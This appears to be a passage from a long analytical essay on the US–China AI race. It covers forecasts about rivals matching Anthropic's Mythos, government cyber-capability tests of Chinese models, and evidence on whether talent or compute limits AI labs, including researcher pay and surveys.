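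K3's release also showed how easily people mistake matching the leaders for overtaking them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Moonshot's model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding, which covers the visible part of websites. The headline claimed more than the article's opening, which said that K3 had caught up with models that "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago". Axios also warned that new American models might restore the lead, as they did in the autumn. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, noted that K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index and that the comparison left out Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's unofficial ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score is right, K3 was no evidence that Chinese developers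 had begun to catch up faster.

Anthropic forecasts that China could overtake the United States in AI, but only under certain American policies. *2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published in May, describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models, and may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese companies compete close to the frontier. The announcement describes China "even overtaking America" in the second scenario, while the paper's summary describes only a neck-and-neck race.

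Amodei's later statements follow the same pattern. In July he wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers "within a few months of the US frontier" but not level with it or past it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*. He argued that without American chips they could not build more powerful models than the United States. In September he predicted that his proposed measures would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. Overall, he expects Chinese companies to keep matching American models from a few months earlier, but thinks they can overtake only if American policy allows it.

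Amodei's critics say these forecasts serve Anthropic's business. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper open models. American critics have made similar accusations, and in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) he replied that he had never advocated banning open-weight models. Anthropic does gain if its rivals have fewer chips. That doesn't make the forecast false, but it is a reason to check it against results, which will be hard because the forecast depends on what governments do. The US Commerce Department has since made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. If the restrictions hold and the lead is still under a year in 2028, Anthropic's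 more hopeful scenario will have failed.

### Has anyone matched Claude Mythos?

Forecasts about Claude Mythos Preview should be easier to score because they concern when other developers will match it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because it had found unknown security flaws in every major browser and operating system. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 13 April that Mythos was "not a special model". He predicted that other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that open models from China would follow within a year and a half, by October 2027. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports both predictions.

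Amodei expected Chinese models to catch up sooner. On 5 May he told an audience from the financial industry that they were six to 12 months behind and would catch up with Mythos in that time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. That means between November 2026 and May 2027. He wanted companies to fix their software before then, and a near deadline made his case and his product more urgent. But the forecast also went against his commercial interest, because it meant Anthropic's most impressive model would have cheap equivalents within a year. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor, who is outside the labs, gave a similar estimate in April, saying defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up, as quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

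Clark's prediction about other companies came true quickly on at least one measure. Axios reported in April that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on CyberGym, a test of cyber ability that Anthropic regards as informative, against 83.1 for Mythos Preview. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* reports these scores and takes them as evidence that Mythos was no great leap. Epoch AI reached a different conclusion with its cyber version of the ECI, which put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. A rival could therefore nearly match Mythos on one cyber test while remaining well behind on others.

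OpenAI had probably caught up on general capability by September, when GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the ECI than Claude Fable 5.1, a later public model from the same line as Mythos. This was about five months after Mythos's limited release in April.

Whether any Chinese model has matched Mythos also depends on the task. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that security researchers had found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios but behind the American leaders in other areas, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Building an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack, is harder than finding the flaw. In July British and American government testers examined K3's ability to do this in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench,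 gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web-page code and measures how far it gets towards a complete attack. Another simulates a company network with 32 steps between the attacker and the goal, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
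|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws used to run any code on the target, of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Network attack, average steps completed, of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the best American model finished it six or seven times in ten. These columns compare K3 with the leaders of July, but the forecasts were about Mythos as it stood in the spring. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on the same network in April, the model averaged 22 steps and finished three times in ten. Three months later, K3 was five steps short of that average and more than 11 steps short of the July leaders. On exploits, K3 was far behind both the April Mythos Preview and the July leaders.

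A test published in November looks better for the Chinese developers. The Israeli company A Security built web applications with planted flaws and had each model control the same attack software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find each flaw at least once in three runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Both matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But A Security did not test any Anthropic models, and attacking a small web application is much easier than breaking into Chrome.

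Nobody appears to have shown that a Chinese model equals Mythos in all areas. In an article current on 1 December, 80,000 Hours still expected one "within months". Stamos's six months ended in October, so he was right at most about finding bugs. Amodei's window opened on 5 November and closes in May, and Clark's closes in October 2027, so neither forecast has failed yet. In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would need 11 months from April to reach Mythos's general level, which means March.

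### What the misses have in common

Of the forecasts made before 2026, Zuckerberg's and Musk's claims that they would lead clearly failed. Altman's failed only in the version that omits the budget, Suleyman's probably failed, and Anthropic's is still open. The errors were in the direction that suited the speaker. Altman, who was ahead, made catching up sound harder than it proved for companies with enough money, while Zuckerberg and Musk expected to catch up sooner than they did.

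Zuckerberg and Musk also both seem to have projected their own company's progress while giving too little weight to what the leaders might do in the meantime. Seven weeks after their announcements, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which raised the level needed to lead through a method neither man had mentioned. The release would not have undermined a forecast that they would only match the leaders' existing models.

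This pattern comes from five public statements, and two of them hardly count as misses. All came from company heads or a fundraising document, none included a probability, and people remember them because they were striking. If an engineer told colleagues in 2024 that her company would probably stay six months behind, her forecast may have been better, but no newspaper would have printed it.

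## Why do some say talent is the limit?

The best-known version of this claim comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. In *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (2025), he argued that compute was becoming more abundant and that talent was "the new bottleneck in AI". A year earlier, he wrote, everyone had talked about cluster size, and the cost of running a lab had narrowed the field to five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. He then listed newcomers that named talent as their main advantage: DeepSeek; Safe Superintelligence (SSI), co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever; and Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Google and Meta were still under pressure despite their enormous clusters. Cahn concluded that clusters alone were not enough and that the next advance would take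 new ideas, which only a few people could supply.

Sequoia backs start-ups, which gain if a good team can compete without a giant data centre. But people who run large laboratories have made similar arguments. The case has several parts that can be checked separately.

### Chips for sale, experienced people scarce

A company with enough money can order or rent chips, and one H100 is as good as another. But few people have trained a leading model, and they are not interchangeable. Lee Gwi-jeon's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다* (2026) reports that Aaron Sines, an AI recruiter, guessed that 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, can both develop and deploy a large foundation model. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes a Chinese recruiter who counted 200 people in China who could lead a large pretraining run. Recruiters earn fees from the shortage, so they may exaggerate it. But when ByteDance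 listed the core researchers it wanted to hire in 2024, it also named only a few hundred.

The claim about chips looks weaker now. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* said that either much new capacity could come online that year and make compute even cheaper, or many construction projects could run late. By the autumn, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost 60 per cent more than a year before, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Cloud companies were demanding multi-year contracts with as much as 30 per cent up front. Even rich buyers could fail to get chips. Anthropic asked Meta for some, and Meta decided against it for the time being.

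Hiring people can also be quicker than obtaining chips. Cahn himself observed that AI employment contracts are short and that a rival can poach anyone at any time, whereas an average AI data centre takes about two years to build. Meta opened its superintelligence laboratory within 20 days of announcing its investment in Scale AI, whose chief executive came to run the laboratory. The shortage Cahn described limits the field as a whole more than any one company, because poaching does not increase the total supply of talent.

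### Knowing what to try

Training a model involves hundreds of choices about its size, the mixture of data, the order of the stages and the small tricks that keep a run stable. Chinese researchers call these choices together a "recipe". Teams never publish much of it, including which data they threw away, which experiments failed, and what they would change next time. A company that lacks this knowledge has to repeat the failures at its own expense. Wallstreetcn reports that one complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, or even more than 100 million (about $14 million), so a wrong choice of method can cost far more than several researchers' salaries.

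Wallstreetcn gives the example of Cheng Ye'an, who worked on Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and then moved to Moonshot, where he is listed as a contributor to Kimi K3. An industry source told the outlet that he mainly worked on post-training for agentic coding, one of Zhipu's strengths. It is hard to know how much difference he made to K3, because Moonshot had many other engineers and may already have been working on the same problem.

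Even a team that has the recipe must decide which experiments to run next. People in the field call good judgement about this "research taste". Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes one form of it, the "yolo run", in which a researcher makes many ambitious changes at once, relying on intuition instead of testing them one by one as most people would have to. If the intuition is right, the company saves the compute that the separate tests would have used, so talent directly raises algorithmic efficiency.

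Sutskever has made the most detailed first-hand case that ideas matter more than scale. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas". He said that people with good ideas in the 1990s lacked the computing power to demonstrate them convincingly, but that computers are now large enough that proving an idea may not take much more. He noted that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped to create, used two graphics chips, that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64, and that OpenAI's o1 was not the most compute-heavy project of its day.

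Mark Zuckerberg similarly told investors in July 2025 that he was increasingly convinced a small, talent-dense team was best for frontier research, because the work needs the smallest group that can keep the whole system in mind. Cahn said in a June 2025 interview that Meta and other laboratories were capping research teams at about 50 people, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's David Cahn* (2025). He added that the bet on small teams depended on compute being a lasting advantage, because ideas leak so easily. If a rival can copy a small team's discovery within months, that team can stay ahead only by having more chips to apply it.

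The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Sutskever chose them knowing that they had worked, and nobody has counted the small teams whose ideas failed. The Transformer came from Google and o1 from OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that scaling laws and modern language models also came from those two companies, and argues that organisations with the most compute have produced many of the most notable innovations. A successful experiment may need only 64 chips, but the team behind it may have needed many more to find out which experiment would succeed and whether its results held at scale.

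Patel put this objection to Sutskever, asking how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer without the compute other labs have. Sutskever replied that SSI's research compute was closer to theirs than people assumed, because SSI had raised $3 billion and its larger competitors spent much of their money on serving customers and on staff who sell and improve products. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised. Sutskever answered that OpenAI had to divide its compute among many more projects.

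He also conceded that much more compute does help to build the very best system, especially when every company works "within the same paradigm". CTech's *Ilya Sutskever*, a summary of the interview, omits this qualification from its headline, which gives AI's bottleneck as "ideas, not compute". Sutskever was arguing that a small company can discover and prove a new method. But most second-tier developers are trying to match the leaders using the leaders' own methods, and he considers compute one of the big differentiators in that situation.

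### What high pay measures

In July 2025 the consultancy SemiAnalysis reported that Meta typically offered researchers it was poaching for its new laboratory $200 million over four years, about 100 times what their peers earned, and that leaders at OpenAI had turned down offers of a billion dollars. Accounts of the largest sums conflict. Sam Altman said Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million, but Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving one. A Meta spokesman said the $100 million combined several kinds of pay, according to Huxiu's *AI 人才的天价年薪* (2026). Epoch AI roughly estimates that superstar researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues.

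Epoch AI argues that a researcher paid 100 times as much as another does not necessarily get 100 times as much done, drawing on the economist Sherwin Rosen's account of superstars. Rosen showed that small differences in ability produce large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a large market and several less able people cannot replace a better one. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but few people remember who came second. Pay at the 90th percentile is 1.4 times the median among American truck drivers, who serve one customer at a time, and 4.2 times the median among actors, whose work can reach millions.

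Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. One researcher's improvement can reach nearly a billion ChatGPT users. Extra researchers can't make up for a lack of exceptional ones, partly because scarce compute limits how many experiments a lab can run.

Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of the ten, and a superstar learns something from three. Hiring more very good researchers helps little, because they find the same two insights, so the laboratory will pay a lot for the superstar's third. If the laboratory could run 20 equally promising experiments, however, the very good researcher would get four insights, more than the superstar gets from ten. Chips are the binding constraint in this example even though the superstar earns an enormous premium. In practice, a laboratory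 runs its most promising experiments first, so the next ten would add less than the first ten.

How much a company will pay also depends on its compute bill. To a first approximation,

annual value of a researcher = proportional gain in the productivity of compute × annual spending on compute

A researcher who makes compute 1 per cent more productive is worth $100 million a year to a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on compute, but only $1 million to one that spends $100 million. Based on Epoch AI's spending estimates, a 1 per cent gain on R&D compute would have been worth about $41 million to Anthropic in 2025 and, at an annual rate, about $1.9 million to MiniMax. High pay for researchers is therefore to be expected if talent is scarce, but also if compute is scarce and laboratories spend enormous sums on it.

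A worsening chip shortage can even raise researchers' pay when they have become neither more skilled nor scarcer. If rents rise by 60 per cent and the first laboratory keeps the same number of chips, its bill rises from $10 billion to $16 billion, and the value of the researcher's 1 per cent gain rises from $100 million to $160 million.

Zuckerberg has justified his offers this way. The blogger M.G. Siegler quotes him as saying that if a company is going to spend "hundreds of billions of dollars on compute", it makes sense to do whatever it takes to get the 50 or 70 best researchers. Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that their pay was "still quite small" compared with the overall investment in data centres. According to Huxiu, the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also called such offers cheap compared with the value the business creates.

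Pay is larger relative to compute at Anthropic. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The quarterly figures in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* imply that it spent about $3.1 billion on staff in the same period, about a third as much. The staff figure includes salespeople and managers, but it excludes $2.9 billion of share awards that Anthropic would have recorded by the end of June if it had already gone public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

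The value from the formula is a ceiling on pay. The researcher's actual pay depends on who else is bidding for her and whom else they could hire. If the only other bidder is the laboratory with a $100 million compute budget, an offer slightly above $1 million may be enough to win her. If two laboratories with $10 billion budgets want her, they may bid her pay up towards $100 million. But if the next-best candidate would make compute 0.9 per cent more productive, a laboratory with a $10 billion budget loses only $10 million a year by hiring him instead, so she is worth at most that much more than he is. This difference between the best and next-best candidates doesn't show how much 100 more researchers would add.

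Companies may also pay more than these sums, because the formula values a gain only by the compute it saves. Epoch AI points out that laboratories believe they are racing for a prize that could be worth trillions of dollars a year, so even a slightly better chance of winning can justify a very large offer. A recruit may also know the results of expensive experiments that the company hasn't run. Part of her pay then buys what a rival used its compute to learn, and that part of her value falls once her new colleagues know it too.

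### More people on the same chips

If a developer hires more researchers without adding chips, the new researchers may duplicate their colleagues' discoveries as well as lengthen the queue for the chips. If each researcher finds a fifth of the ideas still undiscovered, then out of 100 ideas the first finds 20, the second 16 and the third about 13. Epoch AI describes a model by the economist Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which the value of each additional researcher of the same quality falls in this way. The value would fall more slowly if the researchers coordinated or had different interests, because their discoveries would overlap less.

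These diminishing returns are a reason not to hire large numbers of people, but few advocates of the talent argument recommend that. They argue that a lab needs a few exceptional people. If Zuckerberg is right that the best team is small, a lab without such a team would gain enormously from hiring one, but a lab that already had one would gain little from a second of equal quality. Talent would then be the limit for the first lab but probably not for the second.

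### Choosing an employer for its chips

A laboratory's lack of good researchers may itself result from a lack of compute. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, had several offers in 2023 and chose OpenAI's, which was not the best-paid, because it promised him people and compute for the research he wanted to do, as Lee Gwi-jeon reports in *연봉보다 먼저 묻는 ‘GPU 사용권’*. Zuckerberg has openly used compute to recruit, calling "basically the most compute per researcher" a strategic advantage for attracting the best people as well as for doing the work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

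Researchers care about how much compute their own projects get, which may be little even at a company with a great deal. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. Hindustan Times reports this sequence but doesn't establish that the cut caused his departure.

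Experience also depends on compute. Lee Gwi-jeon describes a cycle in which the laboratories with the most compute train the next generation of skilled researchers, who then work on the next leading models. Epoch AI therefore expects the compute-rich laboratories to have the best talent already. These laboratories also pay junior researchers more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay them about $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays $100,000 to $200,000. After adjusting for the cost of living, DeepSeek's pay is still roughly half as much.

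Researchers choose laboratories for more than their chips. In *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026), researchers said they also care about influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own approach. Radical Ventures, which invests in new laboratories, reports that candidates join these laboratories to invent the next paradigm and join the large ones to optimise the current one. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI or Google at the end of 2025, yet its number of researchers grew by about 150 per cent in a year, according to data cited by Huxiu. Talent-first laboratories also have trouble keeping people. In July 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She said the role was affecting her health, and The Information reported days later that she was rejoining OpenAI.

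### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

The level of researchers' pay can't show whether talent or compute is the limit, but changes in pay might help. If researchers earn so much because they save expensive compute, their pay should fall if chips become much cheaper and laboratories keep the same number. If good researchers are the main shortage, their pay should hold up or rise, because laboratories would still need people who could use the chips well. Recent experience fits the first explanation, since chip rents and pay both rose in the year to autumn 2026. One engineer at a large Chinese company told Wallstreetcn that the going rate for an ordinary algorithm researcher had doubled to more than two million yuan. But investors also put far more money into AI in that period, which could have raised both chip rents and pay.

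Pay differences between employers are informative only when the researchers are comparable. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the top Chinese packages at $2.8 million a year, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for American superstars. Lower spending on compute would explain the gap, but so would less exceptional researchers. Wallstreetcn, however, reports that a few people at each Chinese company earn more than 100 million yuan, five times ChinaTechNews' maximum. A better test would follow researchers who move between laboratories with very different amounts of compute. Their results should change little if they depend mainly on the researcher's own judgement, but should improve or deteriorate with the cluster if they depend mainly on compute.

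The most direct evidence of whether a lab lacks talent or compute would be the queue of experiments waiting to run on its cluster. A queue of promising experiments would suggest a shortage of compute, while a queue of poor ones, or idle chips, would suggest a shortage of talent. Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", but this refers to customer demand, which could exceed supply even if its researchers had all the chips they could use.

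The effects of talent and compute are easier to separate when only one of them changes, as sometimes happens when a company buys a large cluster before it has the staff for it or loses senior researchers but keeps its chips. If a developer still trails after gaining chips and then advances quickly after hiring a new team, talent was probably the limit. The comparison works only if its compute stayed about the same while it hired, and the companies that hire most aggressively are usually buying chips too.

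## What do AI researchers say holds back their own work?

Two studies that asked AI researchers about constraints on their work got nearly opposite answers. In 2022, several hundred American AI researchers mostly put talent ahead of compute. In 2024, most of a group of five from leading AI companies said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress. The two groups did very different work and answered different questions.

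### A survey from before ChatGPT

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the larger survey in June and July 2022 (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). CSET collected email addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Most of them were academics, so CSET added 3,894 people from LinkedIn, some with job titles such as machine-learning engineer and others in technical roles at 46 AI start-ups. Students and workers could take part if they built, developed, studied or maintained AI systems at least some of the time.

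CSET's 2023 report and the 2024 conference paper describe the same survey, but the report gives the number of respondents as "more than four hundred" and the paper gives "more than 500". The larger figure includes the 410 people who finished the questionnaire and another 123 who answered part of it. CSET left out 47 answers that arrived through personal networks, after checking that they didn't change the core results. If every address on the list received an invitation, 1.7 per cent of the people invited answered at least part of the questionnaire and 1.3 per cent finished it. Of those who finished, 67 per cent worked in universities and 29 per cent in industry.

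The questionnaire asked respondents to think of the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, and to rate how important different factors were to its success. Ninety per cent called "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. It also asked what they would spend the money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Fifty-two per cent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

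In the third set of questions, Gelles and colleagues asked how often in the past two years a shortage had made respondents reject, revise or abandon a project, and compared average scores on a five-point scale. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of compute, and 43 per cent had never rejected one for lack of compute. But they revised projects about equally often for lack of compute and for lack of researchers, and 76 per cent had revised a project at least "sometimes" because they had too little compute.

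The 90 per cent figure is the least useful of these because it measures importance rather than scarcity, and it comes from skilled people judging whether skill matters. The budget question comes closest to identifying the binding constraint, but it covers how people would spend an extra dollar, whereas the binding constraint is the input that would help most if each grew by the same proportion. Doubling a modest grant may pay for a doctoral student but very little of a computing cluster. The answers also changed when people were asked which kinds of government help they would find useful: 325 chose grants, 268 chose compute and only 148 chose technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people may have pictured staff they hadn't vetted themselves.

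### The heaviest users worry most

Researchers who had used more chip time on their most demanding project worried more about having enough compute to contribute to future research, and had more often changed their plans because they lacked it. Academics near the top of the usage range worried most. CSET also reports that heavy users more often made compute their first budget priority.

Gelles and Kinoshita's own explanation, given in AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), is that academics with few chips had already settled into subfields and projects that didn't need many, so they no longer felt the shortage. One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The 43 per cent who never rejected a project for lack of compute must include some researchers like this, who rarely have to reject such projects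 because they don't consider them.

A company that wants to match the leaders can't choose its projects this way, because it has committed itself to a project that needs more compute than almost any other. Few of CSET's respondents had worked on anything comparable. The survey's top category for a single project was more than 500,000 GPU-hours, and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the category below, which began at 50,000. OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4.5 took about 200 million chip-hours, going by the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. GPT-4.5 came after the survey, but a run needing a hundredth as much compute would still have used four times the top category's threshold. The industry respondents also reported roughly the same GPU-hours as the academics, which would be very odd if many of them had been training leading models.

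The survey's timing also limits its relevance. CSET finished it four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not yet exist. CSET never claimed to be describing such companies. Micah Musser, the lead author of its report, argued in The Hill that policy should suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". Gelles and colleagues concede that compute constrains progress towards more general models, but say that this affects a small minority of researchers. Second-tier developers employ people from that minority. The most relevant result for these developers is that researchers who use more compute worry more about it, which suggests that compute is a constraint. But this is only a correlation, and people who choose compute-heavy work would worry more about compute in any case.

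### Five researchers and an imaginary workforce

The smaller study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), drew on interviews in March 2024 with only five people, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers found them through their own professional networks. They asked each person to imagine a company where each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much labour. The copies would run on their own chips, and the supply of chips for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent pace.

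The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone and how soon the company would make progress that would otherwise take years.

| Researcher | Speed of own project | Progress in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 |
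| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in 0.3; 10 in 3 to 4 |
| 5 | No figure | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 in 1 to 2 |

Even the most optimistic answer, a factor of 20, is far below 900. Most of the five said this was because the company would still have to wait for its experiments to run. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, similarly thought that if it had much faster AI workers, most of the time on its own projects might go to running experiments, collecting data from people and waiting for feedback.

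These answers don't show that compute was the main constraint in 2024. If a company had 900 times its present labour, almost anything else would become the main constraint, including things that hardly mattered before. The case for talent also rests on a few exceptional people with better judgement, whereas the copies in this scenario had exactly the same judgement as the staff they replaced.

In the interviews, one researcher said that compute already limited experiments because there was a backlog waiting to run. This is weaker evidence than it would be if we knew how many of those experiments were worth running. Another thought that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little further training, was limited more by talent than by compute. A third remark was that some methods work only on large models, which matters for followers with few chips. For example, learning from human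 ratings improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2, so a laboratory that could test it only on small models might discard a good idea.

The five researchers disagreed most about how much more they could achieve with the same chips by planning their work better. Two expected better-designed experiments to speed up the experimental part of a project by 10 to 15 per cent, while two expected a speedup of at least twofold and as much as four- or fivefold. Estimates of the gain from allocating chips and staff better ranged from 5 per cent to a factor of 100. One researcher said that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could. If that is right, a laboratory with competent staff and a long queue of experiments should buy chips. The researcher who expected a hundredfold gain would presumably advise it to reallocate its existing chips and staff first.

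### A tenth of the compute, or better colleagues

Other polls have asked more direct questions, but again few respondents were known to have worked at a leading company. Kokotajlo and Lifland gathered the answers below while working on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and report them in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). They call the two polls on compute informal and unscientific.

| Respondents | Change | Median speed of research |
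|---|---|---|
| 185 people on Twitter | Ten times the compute | 1.2 to 2 times, towards the top of the range |
| 6 AI safety researchers | Ten times the compute | 1.18 times |
| 6 AI safety researchers | A tenth of the compute | 0.6 times |
| 8 current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | All colleagues as good as the company's best, compared with all at its median | 6.25 times |

Asked how fast their research would go with a tenth of the compute, the safety researchers gave answers from 0.2 to 1, where 1 means no slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that people at the frontier depended more on compute. They guessed that frontier research would slow to 40 per cent of its present speed, but no frontier staff gave that figure.

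These figures and Forethought's interviews allow a rough comparison of the elasticities of research progress with respect to labour and compute, assuming each is constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland average the five researchers' answers to about a fivefold speed-up. They double it to ten for software progress alone, because about half of all progress comes from larger training runs, which extra staff wouldn't speed up. A tenfold gain from 900 times the labour implies an elasticity of 0.34. The six safety researchers' estimate that work would fall to 60 per cent speed with a tenth of the chips implies an elasticity of 0.22 for compute, which would make labour the binding constraint. The guess that frontier staff would fall to 40 per cent implies 0.40, which would make compute the binding constraint.

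The comparison probably overstates the importance of compute relative to staff. The first doubling of staff should add more than an average doubling on the way to 900 times, so 0.34 is likely too low for a company deciding whether to hire. Losing compute also seems to hurt more than gaining it helps, judging by the safety researchers' two answers. Gains may be limited because chips sit mostly idle while people write code. For that reason, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a team using a fifth of its company's chips would work only about 1.5 times as fast if it got all of them. But these polls concern the speed of research. A developer that lost nine-tenths of its compute would also have to shrink its final training runs, which would weaken its models even if its researchers were as inventive as before.

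Only the question about colleagues tests the effect of researchers' quality, and its answer strongly supports the case for talent. The eight respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to choosing and interpreting experiments better, and most of the rest to engineering. Since no real company consists entirely of median staff, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that raising everyone at an actual company to the level of its best would speed up research 2.5 times. With an elasticity of 0.40, a company would need ten times the compute for the same gain. But the respondents were friends of the two forecasters, and although a developer can buy more chips, it can't hire a whole staff as good as the best researcher at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

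No one in these polls was asked how much a laboratory would slow down if it lost half its researchers, which is closer to what happens when a rival hires away its staff.

### What people can report about themselves

Researchers are poor judges of their own productivity even after it has changed. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026), published in May, thought AI tools had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that perceived gains differed from measured ones. Respondents to the polls on compute had a harder task, because they had to estimate the effect of a change that hardly anyone has experienced. Researchers' answers are also sometimes inconsistent. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each Forethought interviewee's separate estimates for fewer bugs, better design and so on, the implied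 speed-ups averaged 14x, nearly three times the overall figure the interviewees had given directly.

Self-interest may also bias the answers. In CSET's survey, 59 per cent strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, but only 40 per cent expected it to drive the next. The share who said the same of better algorithms rose from 31 to 53 per cent. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, CSET warned that self-interest and self-importance might influence such predictions, since people who design algorithms may like to think that future progress depends on them. Heads of research may be tempted to overstate the importance of compute when they are asking for a larger cluster, so Lin Junyang's remarks at AGI-Next about his team's shortage of compute deserve the same caution.

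People also notice the shortage nearest to them. An engineer waiting for chips to run a job will say that compute is scarce, and a manager who has spent six months failing to fill a post will say that talent is. Both are right about the shortage they see, but neither can tell which one holds the company back more.

Researchers are much better sources on events than on hypothetical rates of progress. They know how long their last experiment waited, why they dropped a project and what they would buy next. CSET asked mostly about such things, but it surveyed people far from the frontier. The interviews and polls reached a few people near the frontier and asked them mostly about hypothetical situations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates the relevant population at thousands or tens of thousands, and notes that the extent to which compute limits their work "is not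 publicly established". Company data haven't settled the question either, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite conclusions with two different models. A survey could help by asking staff at leading and second-tier developers how long their last ten experiments waited for chips and how many were worth running.

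## What do the data say about trading researchers for compute?

A developer that can't get more chips may still be able to hire more researchers, who can design experiments more carefully and reject weak ideas before testing them. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. When it is near zero, more of either input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. When it is high, extra researchers can make up for missing chips, and vice versa.

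### A worked example

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function:

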